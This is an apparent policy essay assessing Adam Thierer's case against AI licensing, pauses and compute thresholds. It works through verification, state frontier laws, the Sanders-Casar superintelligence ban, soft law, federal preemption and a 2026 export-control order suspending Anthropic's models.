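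On repression, he quotes Maxwell Tabarrok's essay *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* (2022): "Global totalitarianism is its own existential risk." This is a strong objection because a permanent worldwide tyranny would fit the usual definition of an existential catastrophe, so anyone who wants such a system to prevent extinction has to count that risk too.

Thierer writes that Bostrom admits the dangers of surveillance but suggests surveillance is worth the sacrifice. When a commenter raised a similar point under Tabarrok's essay, Tabarrok conceded that Bostrom argues only "pro-tanto", meaning that he offers a reason for surveillance that other reasons may outweigh, not a recommendation to adopt it.

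The bigger problem for Thierer is that the surveillance is meant for dangers a person could create at home, but training a frontier model takes a data center with thousands of specialized chips and a huge electricity supply. A government can find such a data center without watching everyone's laboratory.

### Whether rival states would stop

Thierer also argues that bans and pauses are futile because "many nations" would never agree to them. He notes that more than 30 countries, including the United States, China, Russia and India, refused to sign the 1997 treaty against land mines. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention and immediately began violating it in secret. Russia has said it won't comply with a ban on killer robots, and the United States prefers a code of conduct. In early 2023, inspectors found that about 2.5 tons of uranium had gone missing in Libya, and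 Thierer asks how governments would control algorithms if they can't keep track of uranium.

Governments refuse to give up land mines and killer robots because they expect to gain from having them. Supporters of a pause think superintelligence is different, since a system that nobody can control would be as dangerous to its owner as to anyone else. The Future of Life Institute made this argument in its FAQs, and Yudkowsky wanted the United States to show China that it was not seeking an advantage. So the futility argument is convincing as long as leaders think of advanced AI as a powerful weapon, but much weaker if they come to fear it as Yudkowsky does.

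Even a government that wanted an agreement would need to verify that others were keeping it. The signatories asked for a "verifiable" pause without explaining how anyone would check. Mauricio Baker is fairly hopeful about verification in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), which Thierer cites in a footnote. Baker concludes that, with enough preparation, checking AI development that relies on thousands of specialized chips need not be harder than the problems inspectors managed in nuclear arms control. The preparation includes secure ways to inspect the hardware without exposing a developer's secrets. That would only partly answer the uranium comparison, since inspectors also have to find the chips.

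Thierer accepts narrow controls on exporting AI hardware to clearly hostile states, though he expects buyers to evade them. But such controls would be pointless if computing power were as hard to restrict as he suggests elsewhere in the study.

His argument about new dangers is stronger. He warns of what he calls risk substitution, in which a policy replaces one bad outcome with another. A country that stopped alone might be exposed to an enemy that didn't, and sabotage or a preemptive strike on a rival's program could start a war. Yudkowsky's article supports this argument because it openly accepts the danger of war.

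### Failing controls and small risks

Thierer's study argues mainly that global controls on AI would not work, and much less that the danger is too small to need them. He spends about fifteen of its 31 pages explaining why such controls would fail or do harm. He spends about two on exaggerated threats, adds the Russell example at the end, and does not estimate how likely an AI catastrophe is. He mentions Joseph Carlsmith's paper on whether AI systems might seek power, one of the more careful arguments for the risk, only in a footnote.

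In the inequality for deciding when a review is worth its delay, this is an argument that *q*, the chance that the control works, is low. It barely affects *p*, the chance of the harm. If *q* is close to zero, the control is a bad idea however large the danger, so Thierer can reject a global ban without showing that the risk is small. He would need to show that to reassure readers, though. Yudkowsky agrees that governments will not adopt a worldwide shutdown, and concludes that everyone will probably die.

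### Compute thresholds

The practical form of the dispute is whether the law should single out models by the computation used to train them. A standard estimate is

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. A model with 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens, the figures for Meta's Llama 3.1 (2024), therefore needs

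6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations

This is above the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ and below the 10²⁶ common in American rules. To reach 10²⁶, Meta would have had to train the same model on about 41 trillion tokens.

| Rule | Threshold | Main requirement | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Testing, risk reduction and incident reports | Has applied since August 2025 |
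| Biden's executive order, October 2023 | 10²⁶, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Reports to the government on training and safety tests | Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| California's SB 1047 | 10²⁶ and over $100 million in training costs | Safety plans and the ability to shut a model down | Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Published safety frameworks and incident reports from large developers | In force since January 2026 |
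| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | Published safety frameworks and incident reports from large developers | Takes effect in January 2027 |

In the first of his two objections to controlling computing power, Thierer predicted that governments would ignore calls to restrict their total capacity because they were spending heavily to expand it. On the day Yudkowsky's article appeared, the British government was promoting a £900 million plan for AI research computing that included a new supercomputer. Thierer was right about the spending, but the rules in the table don't restrict total capacity. A government can build a supercomputer and still require a report from anyone who trains a very large model on it.

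He also argues that the technology is too widespread to control, since people can do AI research at home on ordinary hardware. His source is a 2016 article, written before the era of large language models. A consumer graphics card performing 10¹⁴ operations a second would need about 32,000 years to reach 10²⁶. In TIME's *The Debate Is Heating Up Over Who Controls Access to AI*, Thierer warned that stopping unlicensed developers from training frontier systems would take "Orwellian" surveillance, but that looks wrong at today's thresholds.

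Thierer's surveillance objection could become right later. If better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given ability to a third every year, then after five years a developer could match a 10²⁶ model with about 4 × 10²³ operations. That would take 130 of those consumer cards one year, leaving aside the difficulty of linking them. A government determined to keep the ability out of everyone's hands would have to lower its ceiling each year, as Yudkowsky proposed, until it was policing small businesses and hobbyists. Enforcement would be harder still because anyone who obtained a copy of a finished model wouldn't need to repeat the training. The objection is therefore weak against a reporting rule for the largest developers but strong against a permanent ban.

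Thierer finished the study before Microsoft published its own plan in May 2023, which included licenses for highly capable models and for the data centers that run them. He responded in a Medium essay whose title included the phrase "the Coming Battle over Computational Control". By September he was warning on the Technology Liberation Front that AI policy might become an "all-out war on computation" and that open-source developers were especially at risk. The concern is reasonable for Microsoft's plan, because someone who gives a model away can't easily meet a licensee's duty to control who uses it. It is exaggerated for Biden's order, which required developers to file reports but not to get a license.

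Thierer's forecast about the states has held up better. In January 2024, a few weeks before a California senator introduced SB 1047, he singled out California and New York as sources of dangerous new measures, and both now have frontier AI laws. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 partly over a concern Thierer doesn't emphasize, that a rule based on a model's size and cost would give the public false confidence because smaller specialized models could be just as dangerous.

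### The Sanders-Casar bill

The idea of a pause reached Congress in September 2026, when Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), Sanders was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders's Senate office, describes a permanent ban on superintelligence and a temporary pause in advanced AI development until a federal regulator sets safety rules. The bill would also direct the government to seek international agreements.

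Thierer and his R Street colleague Nicholas Thielman attacked the bill in *The Sanders-Casar "Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act" is AI Authoritarianism* (2026). They object to its open-ended pause, its cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence and its prison sentences of up to 20 years for some violations. Daniel Castro, president of the think tank ITIF, made a similar case about lost benefits in *Sanders-Casar AI Ban Would Sacrifice American Innovation, Competitiveness* (2026), calling the ban a "profound mistake" that would hold back medicine and science.

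Thierer and Thielman also think this bill contradicts Sanders's earlier proposals for the public to own half of the leading AI companies and share in their profits. The bill and the proposals may be compatible, since Sanders could want the public to profit from ordinary AI while forbidding a more dangerous kind, much as governments tax alcohol and restrict its sale.

That defense depends on the bill separating the two, and its definition makes this difficult. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, defines superintelligence partly as AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. Most people would call that artificial general intelligence, a lower bar. OpenAI released its Astra model on the day of the announcement, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, said the model might already qualify as general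 intelligence, Axios reported. If it did, the permanent ban could cover a product people were already using. The summary's other test, whether a system could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, is much closer to what the sponsors say they fear.

Bloomberg's editors predicted in 2023 that a call for a short pause would grow into something larger. Sanders's *AI Is a Threat to Everything the American People Hold Dear* gives that prediction some support, because it cites the pause letter as a reason for Congress to act. But the six-month pause never happened and the models have become far more capable since then, which could explain Sanders's tougher demand just as well.

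### Limits proposed by developers

On November 30, 2026, Altman and Brockman proposed that AI labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026) that a lab would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The two said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

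This is hard to dismiss as panic among outsiders who don't understand the technology. Thierer could still suspect regulatory capture, because limits agreed among the leading labs might protect their position. The proposal is closer to his preferences than the Sanders-Casar bill is, since it begins with an agreement among companies. But it would leave out any lab that refused to join, the same weakness he finds in treaties.

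The labs would also have to agree on what to measure. OpenAI suggested perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan offered to collaborate but objected in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that the score misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. Training computation is harder to fake, but it becomes a less reliable guide for regulators to a model's abilities as algorithms improve.

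## Existing law and voluntary standards as the alternative

Thierer's alternative to licenses and compute thresholds starts with the powers the federal government already has. In "Is AI Really an Unregulated Wild West?", which he posted on the Technology Liberation Front on June 22, 2023, he counted 2.1 million federal employees, 15 cabinet agencies and 50 independent commissions. He wanted policymakers to see whether these existing institutions were working before adding to them, and then to discuss how to fill the gaps.

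The post mostly lists agency actions. The reasoning behind it comes from the second of Thierer's 2023 studies, *Flexible, Pro-Innovation Governance Strategies for Artificial Intelligence*. He starts from the "pacing problem": technology changes faster than governments can write rules, so a rule about a particular product may be out of date before it takes effect. He therefore prefers soft law, which companies and professional bodies can revise quickly, with courts and agencies as a backstop. He concedes that some restrictions before release "may eventually become more necessary", so he objects partly to the order in which governments act.

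### What the existing powers can do

| Power | What it does | When it applies | Does it cover a general-purpose model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Risk Management Framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) | Gives developers a method for finding and reducing risks | At any stage, if a developer chooses to use it | Yes, but NIST can't make anyone follow it |
| FDA review of medical devices | Requires permission to sell many devices | Before sale, with recalls afterwards | Only if the company intends it for medical use |
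| Recalls by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) | Make carmakers fix safety defects | After sale | Only as part of a vehicle |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) authority over unfair or deceptive practices | Lets the FTC take action against a company | After a false claim, or once a practice injures consumers or is likely to | Yes, for claims about the model and for substantial injury |
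| Civil-rights and credit laws | Forbid discrimination in hiring, lending and housing | After an employer, lender or landlord makes a decision | Yes, when one of them uses it to decide |

FDA review is an odd example for an opponent of pre-market approval, since it is the only power in the table that requires a company to get permission first. The FDA has made this review more flexible since the post, with December 2024 guidance that lets the maker of an AI device get planned software changes authorized in advance. This partly addresses Chilson and Thierer's complaint that developers update AI too often for anyone to review it.

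The February 2023 Tesla recall is a better example for Thierer. He writes that NHTSA mandated it, though formally the agency requested it and Tesla filed the recall while disagreeing with the agency's analysis. The recall covered about 362,000 vehicles with the company's Full Self-Driving software, which Tesla fixed with an over-the-air update. The fix was quick and cheap, and nobody needed a license. But it may not have been enough. The recall partly concerned how the software behaved at intersections, and in October 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation of about 2.9 million Teslas after receiving reports, some of which described cars running red lights.

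The FTC's authority is the broadest on the list. In February 2023 one of its attorneys warned companies against baseless claims about AI and said investigators could "look under the hood". The agency can also impose severe remedies. In December 2023 it barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid for five years from using facial recognition, because false matches had led employees to accuse innocent shoppers. But Rite Aid had used the system from 2012 to 2020, so the ban came long after the harm.

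The statutes on Thierer's list were still in force in 2026, but some of the agency measures were gone. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission removed its memo on hiring algorithms from its website in January 2025. That April, President Trump told agencies to give low priority to disparate-impact cases, in which a practice can be illegal because of its unequal effects, even if unintended. This matters a lot for algorithms because intent to discriminate is hard to prove when software is involved in a decision. The Securities and Exchange Commission, whose chairman had promised action on AI in finance, proposed a rule in 2023 and withdrew it in June 2025. NIST's framework remained in place after the change of administration, and Thierer was still recommending it in September 2025.

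Victims of discrimination can still sue without an agency's help. But a list of federal powers is a poor guide to how much protection people will get, since that depends on who runs the agencies. A new AI agency would have had the same problem, because the president would have chosen its leaders too.

### Testing a model before release

Suppose a developer has trained a model and doesn't know whether it could help someone make a biological weapon. No agency in the table could require a test before release. The FDA has no authority over a chatbot that its maker doesn't intend for medical use, and NIST can only recommend testing. The FTC could act if the company lied about having tested the model.

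Victims could sue afterwards for negligence or a defective product, and Thierer argues that the prospect of lawsuits gives developers a strong reason to make their products safer. He is probably right about ordinary harms, but the incentive weakens as the possible harm grows, because a company can't pay out more than it is worth. A company can recall a model that runs on its own servers by switching it off within hours, but it can't recall one whose files people have already downloaded.

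Thierer advised Congress to regulate the outputs of AI systems instead of their inputs, in the ten principles attached to his testimony for the House hearing "White House Overreach on AI" (2024). A test of dangerous abilities fits that advice better than a compute threshold because it is based on what a model produces. But he wants regulators to judge real-world results, and with a biological weapon they could do that only after the harm had occurred.

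Thierer's own method therefore turns up a gap. His remaining answer is that soft law can fill it.

### How well soft law works

Driverless cars are Thierer's main example. In 2016 NHTSA considered pre-market approval for highly automated vehicles, with aircraft certification as a possible model. The agency noted that certifying an aircraft usually takes three to five years, and that the Boeing 787 took eight years and 200,000 hours of staff time. The Transportation Department then dropped the idea and published guidance in numbered versions, like software, telling companies what they "should consider". Thierer argues that a long approval process would have led to more deaths, because human drivers cause so many.

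That is a good argument against copying aircraft certification, but it covers only federal policy. California has required permits for testing driverless cars on public roads since 2014, and Waymo built much of its business there. In October 2023 the state suspended the driverless permits of Waymo's rival Cruise after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. Federal soft law operated alongside state licensing, so the case is much weaker evidence for soft law alone.

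Voluntary AI standards are plentiful. Thierer cites scholars at Arizona State University who counted 634 soft-law programs from 2016 to 2019, and a survey in which 58 percent of 225 AI startups had adopted principles. Neither figure measures whether the principles changed anyone's behavior. In 2025, Jennifer Wang and colleagues studied this more directly by scoring 16 companies on how well they had kept their voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. The companies averaged about half the available points, and 11 scored zero on their commitment to secure their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The scores rely on public disclosures, so some companies may have done more than they revealed, but commitments that outsiders can't check are a poor substitute for required tests.

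Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology agrees with Thierer that one set of rules can't suit every AI system. But its *Key Takeaways from "Enabling Principles for AI Governance"* advises regulators to start now with today's problems and revise their rules regularly, because the practice will prepare them for more advanced systems.

Thierer also expects soft law to show lawmakers which binding rules would work. This has already happened with frontier safety frameworks, documents in which developers describe the dangers they test for and how they will respond. Leading labs began publishing them voluntarily in 2023. California and New York have since written them into law, and so has Illinois, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Thierer wants Congress to preempt state laws of this kind.

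### Preempting the states

In his January 2024 post on preemption, Thierer wrote that he couldn't find an AI bill in Congress that would block most state rules, and he feared that any bill that passed would add federal mandates on top of them. That May he proposed a "learning period" moratorium on AI regulation. A year later the House passed a version of the idea, a ten-year ban on enforcing many state AI laws. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on July 1, 2025 to remove the ban from a budget bill.

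In his House testimony that September, Thierer asked Congress to preempt state rules on frontier labs and models, because state officials lack the technical expertise and classified intelligence that federal officials have. NIST and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation would oversee frontier safety, and Congress could give them more authority and money. States would keep their general laws against harmful uses of AI and their role in policing, schools and elections.

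Thierer warned that more than 1,000 AI bills were pending across the country. That number exaggerates the burden, since most bills never become law, but the worry extends beyond opponents of regulation. Thierer quoted three Democratic governors who shared it, including New York's Kathy Hochul, who nevertheless signed the RAISE Act three months later.

The main objection to preemption is that if Congress blocked the state frontier laws before writing its own, safety frameworks and incident reports would become voluntary again. Thierer told the subcommittee that Congress could consider "light-touch" federal rules at the same time, such as transparency requirements or tailored liability. But he didn't make preemption depend on them, and his own low opinion of Congress suggests that federal rules could take years to follow.

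A bipartisan House draft from June 2026, by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would have limited the gap by preempting state laws for only three years. Kelley (2026) reported in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* that it would also have written existing federal programs into law. One safety group still thought the draft did too little about advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Transformer reported that by December, Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would have left stronger state laws in place.

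After Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, Thierer predicted in *What the Midterms Mean for Technology and AI* (R Street Institute, 2026) that they would probably not pass a comprehensive AI law. He expected investigations instead, while states added rules on chatbots, deepfakes, algorithmic pricing and robots. Londono, writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (2026), is more hopeful. He thinks the need to survive a presidential veto could push Congress toward a lighter law. The veto threat could also result in no law at all, leaving the state laws as the main binding rules written for frontier models.

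### The June 2026 export-control order

The federal government, however, had already found a way to stop a frontier model without a new law. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter restricting the company's most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Both had the same underlying abilities, but Fable had more safeguards and was for general use. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes an order to cut off all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't reliably sort its users by nationality, so it disabled both models for all customers.

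The order probably relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Under that law, the department can send a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a license requirement immediately and without public notice. The department had often used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

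According to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), it was also the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model. He finds the legal basis plausible but uncertain. It is unclear whether using a model over the internet, which leaves its weights on the company's servers, counts as an export. The House had passed a bill that January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many members thought existing law didn't cover it.

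On June 26 the department restored access to Mythos for a list of trusted partners that included more than 100 companies and federal agencies. Reddie (2026) explains in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that the Commerce Secretary's letter also exempted the foreign employees of those partners and of Anthropic. The department lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable returned the next day. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that Anthropic agreed to give federal authorities its frontier models for testing before release.

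This was an application of existing law, and it subjected Anthropic to a license requirement even without a licensing statute. Thierer had never listed this law among the tools for governing AI. It let officials act faster than they could under any of the powers he did list, and in secret, with no published standard that a company could try to meet.

The case also raises a difficulty for voluntary governance. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said that officials had first asked Anthropic to fix the problem that worried them or withdraw the model, and that the company refused. Anthropic thought the concern was minor. Under a voluntary system, the government had no way to settle the disagreement, whoever was right.

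### The voluntary framework

Ten days before the Commerce letter, Trump signed an executive order on voluntary vetting that disclaimed any mandatory licensing. According to the law firm Taft's summary, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, the order called for a framework under which developers could ask whether a model was a "covered frontier model" and help choose the trusted partners who would get early access. WSGR Data Advisor, another law firm's publication, warned that developers would have little ability to challenge a designation because the record was classified and the order set no standard.

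The administration completed the framework in August but kept it from the public, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Two months later it was still unclear which models the framework covered, Adam Conner wrote in *The Many Open Questions* (2026). Conner, who works for the liberal Center for American Progress and is one of the framework's main critics, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that it is voluntary in name only. OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 on June 26 as a limited preview at the government's request, and Axios reported on July 8 that the administration had approved a broad launch. Conner thinks OpenAI had learned from what happened to Anthropic.

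"De facto licensing" fairly describes what happened to those two developers. One needed a license, and the other waited for approval, with good reason to fear the consequences of going ahead without it. Because the framework is still secret, it is harder to judge whether the term also fits the treatment of later models. In October the White House and several leading AI companies published another voluntary document, a joint commitment on frontier responsibilities. Londono, in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (2026), welcomed it as a path toward self-regulation but thought it left other questions about frontier AI unanswered.

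### The call for a frontier-safety statute

Chilson and Thierer condemned the June order in a Substack post, *What's Worse Than an "FDA for AI"?* (2026). They compared it to the FDA suddenly telling everyone to stop drinking milk without explaining why. They had little sympathy for Anthropic, which they accused of whipping up panic about frontier models, but they feared that unexplained orders would make every company slower to release new models. They asked Congress for a "balanced statutory framework for frontier model safety" with clear standards, transparent procedures and civilian control.

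This is consistent with their 2023 position on licensing. In the same post, they repeat their warning against FDA-style approval and predict that Anthropic will propose it once the export controls end. Thierer also said from the start that Congress could fill gaps in existing law, and by 2025 he was suggesting transparency and liability rules.

Their view of frontier models has changed, though. In 2023 they argued that dozens of agencies already had the expertise to govern AI. Two years later Thierer wanted NIST and its AI center to oversee frontier safety, thereby accepting much of the case for a specialized body, if not for a licensing agency. In the 2026 post they go further and call for a law specifically about frontier safety. They were prompted more by the government's behavior than by any new danger from the models, so the law may be meant mainly to restrain officials.

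Chilson and Thierer don't say what should happen when a model fails a safety test and its developer wants to release it anyway. If officials could block the release, the statute would contain something close to the license they oppose, even with clear standards and a right to go to court. If officials could only ask, they would be in the same position as before June 12, when Anthropic said no. Anthropic favors a power to block unsafe releases under a fair and transparent process. Chilson and Thierer could accept such a power for a few severe dangers and still reject routine approval of every new model, but they would have to say who must prove the danger and how quickly a court could review the decision.
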